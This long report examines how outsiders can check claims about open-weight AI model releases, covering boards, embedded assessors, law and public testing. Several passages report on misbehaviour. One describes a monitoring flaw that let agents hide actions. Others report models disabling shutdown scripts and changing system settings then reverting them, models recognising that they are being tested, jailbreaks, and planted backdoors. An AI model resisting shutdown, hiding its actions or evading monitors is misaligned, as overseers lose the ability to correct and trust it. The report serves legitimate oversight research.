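A board's approval should cover specific files. Mistral trained its Large 4 model for three more weeks between the preview and publication, so a board that had approved the preview wouldn't have approved the weights that went online. A board can avoid this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the files it approved and forbidding staff to upload any others. It can also require a second person to confirm the upload, so that no manager can publish the model alone.

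The directors can cancel the upload until it begins. After that, people can copy the model before the directors hold even an emergency meeting. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, or about 4,200 times an hour on average. If the directors took three hours to meet and order a similarly popular model removed, people would have downloaded it about 12,500 times by then. Some of those downloads would be repeats or automated, but someone needs only one copy to start sharing the model elsewhere.

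#### Afterwards

Directors can still order the company to remove its official files, publish a repaired version and disclose what is wrong with the old one. Disclosure is probably the most useful of these if the danger is new, because companies that run the model need to know which protections to add, and governments need to know what the model could help someone do. Managers may want to say less because they fear lawsuits or embarrassment, so the board may have to insist on disclosure. The board also has to avoid publishing instructions for exploiting the flaw.

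The board will find it harder to learn about problems. OpenAI's committee was to receive reports of monitoring after release, but for downloaded copies those reports can cover only what outsiders notice and pass on. Directors could fund a team to test popular altered versions of the model, and pay researchers who find dangerous ones.

They can also pay for defences. The OpenAI Foundation is unusually well placed to do so because its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. Not For Private Gain reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year, and that resilience to AI is one of its four grantmaking areas. The money could go to fixing widely used software or checking orders for synthetic DNA. Such work protects people against misuse of any developer's model, but it may take years, and an attacker can use the weights immediately.

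Directors can dismiss managers who hid a test result and set stricter rules for the next model. For example, they can lower the maximum risk allowed for publication or require the company to host the model for longer before publishing its weights. They should also have the company leave its own past releases out of any marginal-risk comparison, so that a release they regret doesn't make a more dangerous successor look acceptable.

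## Who outside the company can check its claims before publication?

OpenAI's directors can halt a release, but most of the evidence they see comes from the company's staff. People outside a company can check that evidence only if the company lets them, because the weights, the training data and the test records are private until publication. The access they need depends on what they are checking.

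### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | The model does worse than experts on a biology test | The model, the questions and the software used in the test |
| Strength of safeguards | Fine-tuning doesn't make the model dangerous | The weights, or a service that allows fine-tuning |
| Content of the training data | The developer removed documents about pathogens | The data, and records that link it to this model |
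| Procedure | The committee approved the release after seeing the results | Internal documents and people who can explain them |
| Identity of the files | The published files are the ones the developer tested | A cryptographic fingerprint of the tested files |

Test scores are the easiest claims to check, because a tester can put the same questions to the model through an API. The tester also has to match the software the developer used around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests are a poor guide to a model that can work through a long task with tools.

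A tester using an API also can't see which model is answering. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and to a version called "railfree", which presumably had fewer safeguards. METR couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the weights behind the API were the ones OpenAI would launch. The developer of an open-weight model can remove this doubt by giving the tester the weights, which it plans to publish soon anyway.

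Having the files also lets the tester measure how well the model's refusals withstand fine-tuning, whereas an ordinary API only lets them test refusals against clever prompts. If a second team using different methods also fails to make the model dangerous, the developer's own failed attempt becomes more convincing.

Claims about training data are harder to check because there is so much text. Suppose a developer trained a model on a billion documents and says it removed everything about dangerous pathogens. If its filter missed 100,000 documents, or one in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the filter missed only 100, the checker would need a sample of 30 million for the same chance. A small sample can therefore expose a filter that missed many documents, but not one that missed only a few. To find those few, the checker would have to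 run its own search over the whole dataset.

The checker also has to know that the developer trained this model on this dataset, because a developer could show a clean dataset after training on a different one. Training records would help, but repeating the training run to confirm them would cost about as much as the original run.

An outsider needs dated documents and conversations with the people involved to check whether a developer followed its procedure. A tester who has the model's files can check in minutes whether the published files are the same. The tester records each file's fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file, and compares it with the fingerprint of the published version. Any change to the file changes the string. A tester who has only used the model through an API can't make this comparison.

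### Testers who work before a launch

Most outside checks have come from testers whom the developer invites shortly before it launches a model. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of hacking, planning of laboratory work, and deception, among other things. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, that its testers for o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Early access gives the company more time to act on what the testers find.

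The developer chooses these testers, though it doesn't always pay them. According to RAND's *Canary*, RAND and METR jointly run a project to evaluate models before release, funded mostly by The Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. This funding removes one reason to go easy on a developer, but the testers still depend on the developer for access to its next model.

A developer may also control what an outside tester publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account, much as they did with METR's review of the gpt-oss method. OpenAI decides which outside findings to include in its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models. It told the Future of Life Institute that it includes them "where possible and relevant".

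These testers can't stop a release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the models that this British evaluator has examined, records that it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still released the model in February 2026. A refusal like this doesn't mean that the tester found the model dangerous, but readers can't count the tester as support. They learn of the refusal only if someone publishes it.

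Apollo Research now argues, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that tests just before launch are inadequate even when they go well. It gives three reasons: some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo points out that a test of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

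This is a strong argument for having assessors inside the company. It applies less to assessing what strangers could do with published weights, because strangers receive the final files but none of the company's procedures. For an open-weight release, a thorough attack on the final files is still the most relevant test, and spending time inside the company can't replace it.

### Assessors who work inside the company

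An embedded assessor works inside the developer's offices, with access to some of its internal systems. OpenAI tried this in the summer of 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with an escort and on devices that never left the premises.

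The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't disclose anything it redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. The exercise was useful to OpenAI, but readers of the summary had to take the company's word that the serious flaws were gone.

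The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was even more hurried. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who carried it out first had two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

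#### What the four will do at OpenAI

Apollo Research is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their subject as subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will supply code, datasets, training results and access to intermediate versions of models. It may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material simply because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

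OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who knew that the company had skipped a test therefore could not discuss it with Apollo without the company's knowledge.

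Apollo will publish two reports, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects readers from unverified claims by staff, but it also means that OpenAI learns what its staff have told Apollo.

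Transluce, an American nonprofit, has a shorter and more modest assignment. For six weeks from early December, it will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail:

- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and desks.
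- OpenAI has to approve each member of the team.
- The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can read the raw reasoning they produce.
- Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that are only in internal use.

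The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take disputes there too. Transluce can't order OpenAI to do anything, but it can show an unredacted finding to directors who can, which is the closest any of these assessors comes to being able to stop a release. The two organisations also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include looking at how test results affect release decisions.

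METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro, the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest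 in buying it is still an odd background for an assessor.

#### The gap from Altman's pledge

Critics compared these terms with what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers checking this the main job of such an evaluator.

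The criticism also came from people who had worked on the problem inside OpenAI. The company had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondered why they had to, given Altman's public promise. Both may have reason to be angry with their former employer, but the published terms support their main point, and Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

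OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims.

Some of that is fair. OpenAI gave this much access voluntarily, and the right to publish a list of refused requests is an improvement on the summer's pilot. But Altman's pledge didn't depend on whether standards existed. The limits may also affect the findings. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive conclusion.

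#### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic had announced its own arrangement a month earlier, on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices.

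| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models undermine the controls on them | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI has approved | Employees OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Material withheld | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or property grounds | Whatever OpenAI declines to provide | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
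| Limits on publishing | Redactions, and a rule about employee conversations | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models | Redactions in narrow categories |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the broadest of the three. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. The biology specialists therefore have the weakest rights, even though claims about biological weapons are among those outsiders most want to check. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

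Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the model architecture from assessors because they may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even the architecture, after an internal check, if the risk justifies it. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

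Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners, and they have far fewer of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

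Still, employee-level access addresses a problem outside reviewers had earlier in the year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relies substantially on evidence the company hadn't published, including a staff survey. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, and an embedded team could ask for the rest.

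So far, these programmes do little to check claims about open-weight models. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, and OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. As announced, neither programme includes an assignment to assess how dangerous a model becomes when strangers fine-tune it. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai aren't part of either programme. The terms are useful mainly as a template. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could give METR the same access it has at Anthropic. METR could then check the training data and the approval process as well as the scores.

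### Government testers and the American exemption

Government institutes have some advantages over private testers. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't need a developer's business, and they can work with classified information about weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which the two institutes have tested OpenAI's models before release. The developer decides whether to take part, and neither institute can forbid a launch under such an agreement.

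The American government expanded its role in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. The government can access certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House explained to leading AI companies how the review would work. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, says the review consists of tests and applies only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify.

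Open-weight models are exempt from the US frontier model review, though reports differ slightly on which ones. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, refers to models from American companies, while The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* refers to those from China. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, describe an exemption for open models in general, so it most likely covers both. All three reports rely on unnamed sources or a closed meeting, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Nobody outside the process can therefore compare the reports with the official text or easily tell whether the exemption has changed since August.

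One reason for the exemption is that the White House can't make a Chinese developer submit a model to a voluntary American review. Another is that the best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so a review that looks for new hacking abilities will normally find them in a closed model first. The administration also wants to encourage American open models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said they have a "tremendous role". He also argued that a formal regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its process.

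But the exemption leaves out the models for which a test before release is more valuable, because their developers can't withdraw them later. According to Xinhua, an exempt model might have to undergo review later if its abilities advanced sharply. That would help only if somebody noticed the advance before the weights were public.

### Audits and what the law requires

A tester reports what a model did, while an auditor compares what a company did with a standard and signs an opinion that others can rely on. In finance, the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, but the law sets the standards and a careless auditor can lose its licence. There are AI auditors in name, but so far the law sets few standards for their work and few penalties for carelessness.

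The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments. That is plausible, because the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, but four research projects on chosen topics don't amount to an audit of those controls as a whole.

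The accord applies to companies rather than to types of model, so an auditor could examine how OpenAI, Google or Meta approves an open-weight release. But the auditor isn't required to do so before the files go online. Neither Amazon, which developed Ergo, nor the Chinese developers were among the six original signatories.

State law is slowly becoming stricter. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit works well for checking procedure, such as whether a company kept the records its framework requires, but poorly for checking individual releases. A company that publishes weights at a random time between audits will wait six months on average for the next one. If the auditor then discovers that the company skipped a test, the finding can improve the next release, but the published weights will have been public for months.

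California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to have a safety framework and to issue a report with each new frontier model. The report has to summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the developer may lawfully report that they were not involved at all. The act covers open weights because it defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy. But it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to report on outside evaluators, so a small company with a very capable model could escape that duty.

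The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act exempts many free, open models from some of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A Chinese developer that supplies such a model commercially in the EU has the same duties as OpenAI.

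Article 55 doesn't require anyone outside the company to do the testing. But developers who sign the voluntary code of practice are expected to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These evaluators are also supposed to have appropriate access, but the code doesn't make clear what that means in practice. A developer could give one evaluator the weights and another a week of API access, and argue that both were appropriate.

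Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model. It is the only checker discussed here that can act without the developer's invitation. But a developer doesn't need its approval to publish weights, and if the Commission later orders a recall, that has little effect on copies people have already downloaded.

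### What an outsider could confirm today

If a developer cooperated fully, a competent outside team could confirm a good deal in the month before publication. With the model files and test materials, it could record the files' fingerprints in minutes and reproduce the main scores in days. It could spend the rest of the month trying to remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model to be dangerous, then publish how far it got. The team would not need access to the company's offices or internal messages, and the developer could hardly object that the weights are too secret to share when it is about to publish them.

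Checking the other two claims requires people inside the company. An embedded team with METR's access at Anthropic could compare the dates on test results with the date of approval, and ask employees whether the record is accurate. It could search the training data for material that the developer said it had removed. It would still have trouble proving that the developer used no other data, and it couldn't examine a discussion that nobody wrote down.

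Actual releases have fallen well short of this. OpenAI didn't show METR the thresholds behind its judgement of gpt-oss, Thinking Machines Lab didn't share Inkling's worst-case scores, and Mistral kept training Large 4 after launching the preview that outsiders could test.

Outsiders have to take the most on trust under DeepSeek's new policy, because it doesn't require the company to show its evidence to any of them. Unless DeepSeek chooses to share that evidence, they will have only its word for all five kinds of claim about its next open-weight model until it publishes the files.

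## What can the public check once it has the weights?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can check how the model behaves without the developer's permission. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the developer's tests, try others, fine-tune the model or study how it works inside. The developer can't watch the tests, close the tester's account or ask for redactions.

A downloaded copy also stays the same. The developer of a hosted model can change it at any time, so a researcher who can't reproduce an earlier result may not know whether the first team made a mistake or the model changed. Two teams with the weights can compare file hashes to confirm that they have the same model, and either can rerun the experiment years later. The benefits of open weights listed in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* include a base that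 providers can't change or retire, and safety research that needs access to the weights.

Some of that research is about the calculations a model makes between receiving a question and answering it. An API returns only the model's output, but someone with the weights can record the intermediate results, change some of them and see how the answer changes.

In practice, only a fairly small group can check a large model once its weights are public. A university team might rent enough chips to test one for a few days, but most such teams can't further train a model with a trillion weights. Much of the best public evidence comes from government institutes and specialised safety groups.

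### Repeating the developer's tests

DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model that April and found its performance closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI itself ran the model on cloud computers, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to rule out a mistake in its set-up. It had also committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Five of them show where the disagreement came from.

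| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the well-known public tests and fell well behind on the others. DeepSeek may have chosen to report tests that suited its model, or trained the model in ways that improve scores on well-known tests. CAISI's scores are consistent with either explanation, and neither would mean that DeepSeek reported a false number.

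CAISI combined the results using a method for scoring exams. It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the published scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four.

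AISI tested only V4 Pro's hacking ability, without using DeepSeek's own service. On 70 short tasks, it put the model five months behind the best closed models. On a simulated attack against a whole network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro is therefore somewhere between two and eight months behind, depending on who chose the tests and what they measured.

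Testers who are independent of the developer can still have their own interests. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In the announcement, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the Chinese models "adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. A reader who distrusts CAISI can download the same model and try similar attacks, but can't run the tests that CAISI keeps private.

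Running the files locally also helps show where a behaviour comes from. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek V3.1 locally in 2025 and found that it repeated misleading Chinese state narratives in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones. The American models did so in 2% to 3%. DeepSeek's service-layer filters can't have caused V3.1's answers, because the model wasn't running on DeepSeek's service.

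### Jailbreaks and a shutdown test

In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the safety organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4 Pro's refusals. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried three jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, and these worked in 98% to 100% of cases in every area. Each jailbreak took at most about two and a half hours of work, and the model stayed nearly as capable as usual in biology, chemistry and programming.

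The jailbreak that worked on V4 Pro every time had already been shared on social media for the earlier V3.2, and it needed no changes. DeepSeek had either missed a publicly known flaw or failed to fix it.

FAR.AI's team used DeepSeek's API, so they could have done the same work on a closed model. The result matters more for an open model, because DeepSeek can't block the jailbreak in copies that other people run.

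Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the group ran 34 evaluations and found the model safer than earlier V4 models in several respects. The shutdown result drew the most attention.

*Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, an article in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, describes the design of the shutdown test. The model worked through a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, it received a warning that starting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. It could leave the script alone or alter it and keep working. When the researchers gave only the warning, the model disabled the script in 39% of trials. When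 they also told it explicitly to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2.56%.

The steep fall suggests that the model gives priority to finishing its task unless someone tells it otherwise. Fangcun's researchers don't claim that it consciously tried to avoid shutdown. Other models have done much worse. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The two experiments may differ in ways that affect the numbers, but DeepSeek's model doesn't look unusually resistant to shutdown by comparison.

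Fangcun also observed that in some trials the model changed the computer's settings to get around a restriction and then changed them back. This may be more troubling, because an inspector who looked only at the machine's final state could have missed the change.

Fangcun used the public API and took no money, computing or special access from DeepSeek. It warns that the model often seemed to recognise the evaluations as tests, so it may behave differently in normal use. A researcher with the weights could look for the internal signals that accompany this recognition, suppress them and run the shutdown test again. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that outsiders can scrutinise open-weight models more than closed ones. He adds that the problems Fangcun found are common to the industry.

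### What outsiders can't learn from the files

Outsiders with the weights can test what a model knows, but they usually can't work out which sources it learned from or what the developer removed.

Some findings are hard to explain without the training data. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's model for a program to run an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that 22.8% of the code normally had flaws, but 42.1% did when the request said the program was for Islamic State. The difference could be deliberate sabotage. The training data might also contain worse code connected with some regions and groups, or the model might have picked up a general hostility to them that nobody intended. DeepSeek hasn't provided the data, which would help to settle the matter.

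A model's weights retain traces of some of its history. Cisco has a tool that compares models' weights to estimate which ones are related, and has tried it on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which started from Alibaba's Qwen. No such tool can reconstruct a developer's approval process. If two developers published identical files, one after six months of testing and the other after none, nobody could tell from the files which developer had done the testing.

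#### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Someone who alters a model can also plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Help Net Security describes two demonstrations from 2026. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. When triggered inside a coding tool, the altered model leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

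Both teams showed that such a backdoor is possible. Nobody has publicly established that an official release from a well-known Chinese developer contains one, but ordinary testing is a poor way to look. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all. Researchers can search more efficiently, especially with the weights, but they don't know how long the trigger is or what it makes the model do.

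This is why Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to check the developer's signature before they test the model's behaviour. The developer signs the files' fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can confirm the signature with the matching public key. In minutes, this check can catch a change that years of questioning the model might miss. If a model has no signature, the companies say a business should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

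A valid signature doesn't prove that the model is harmless. If the developer planted a backdoor, or somebody created one by slipping poisoned documents into the training data, the developer will have signed weights that already contain it. A company that downloads a fine-tuned version also needs a signature from whoever did the fine-tuning, because the developer's signature no longer matches the weights.

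Testers have reason to check a model file for hidden code before loading it. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run such code as soon as someone loads the file, so an attacker can use it to compromise the tester's computer.

### Why the findings come late

Before publication, a few invited teams may examine the model's files. Once the weights are public, anyone can examine them, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model if someone finds a serious problem.

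Governments have often been later still. According to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026. Each appeared weeks or months after the model's release, and after the technical analysis was complete. CNAS wants the department to publish within 72 hours of a release. That would greatly help companies deciding whether to use a model, but people would already have downloaded the model about 300,000 times by then if they did so at the rate they were downloading gpt-oss-120b.

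A 72-hour deadline would be far more useful if the developer hosted the model before releasing the weights, as Moonshot did for eleven days with Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 on AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent these attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

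More reassuringly, Kimi K3 never managed to use any of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so with about 20 of them.

This work was unusually quick but incomplete. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the browser test alone. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as earlier models once the weights were public, so the thorough evaluation would come too late to affect the release. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot went ahead and published the weights with a technical report and tools for running AI agents at scale. It is unclear whether Moonshot took the institutes' assessment into account.

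### What a late finding can still change

Users can still choose a different model or use the same one more carefully. Fangcun published its results nine days after V4.1 Flash-1017 came out. The model had been the most used on OpenRouter in its first week, so the findings reached many businesses that were just starting to build on it. They could easily respond by telling the model explicitly to allow shutdown. They would still need to test this instruction in their own software, because Schlatter et al. found that models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) than in the user's message. Putting the shutdown script where the model can't edit it would be safer than relying on an instruction in either place.

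In July 2026, Microsoft and other companies signed a letter defending open weights, which lists customers' freedom to evaluate models for themselves as an advantage. This is a fair point, but such evaluation mostly protects the customers. Criminals can use a report that a model's refusals fail almost every time to choose which model to download.

Public findings also help people who defend against attacks. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders can use measurements of the lag, most recently four to seven months, to estimate how long they have.

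Publishing a flaw also informs attackers. The usual compromise of telling the developer first and the public later doesn't work well with open weights. FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about flaws they can fix and to share unfixed or unfixable ones with the wider community, so that people running the model can respond.

The developer can also consider the findings when making decisions about its next model. DeepSeek's record on this is mixed. It released V4 Pro with a weakness that people had already demonstrated on V3.2, but Fangcun found V4.1 Flash-1017 safer than its predecessors, and in December DeepSeek adopted its policy on publishing weights. Outside criticism may have contributed to those changes, though DeepSeek also had to consider its own government.

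### Giving some testers the files early

A developer can allow some of this checking before release by giving selected testers the weights a few weeks early. The testers could then run every test they wanted on their own machines, try hostile fine-tuning and look inside the model, which the two institutes couldn't do with Kimi K3. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might in future make some weights available only to verified parties. Early access could then last as long as the risk required.

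Each tester who receives the files can leak them, deliberately or through poor security. A leak before the tests are finished would end the developer's control just as publication does, so it makes sense to start with a few organisations that can protect the files. The developer usually chooses these organisations, and their contracts may limit what they can publish. They also have to test the final version, not just a preview like that of Mistral Large 4.

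The larger problem is that a few invited teams are less likely to find a flaw than the many teams that can examine the model once it is published. Suppose a model has a serious but obscure flaw, and any one team has a 2% chance of finding it in a month. If the developer invites five teams to examine the model in the month before publication, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 10%. If 200 teams examine it in the month after publication, the chance is 98%. The invited teams are probably better than average, but even if each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would find the flaw before publication would be only 41%.
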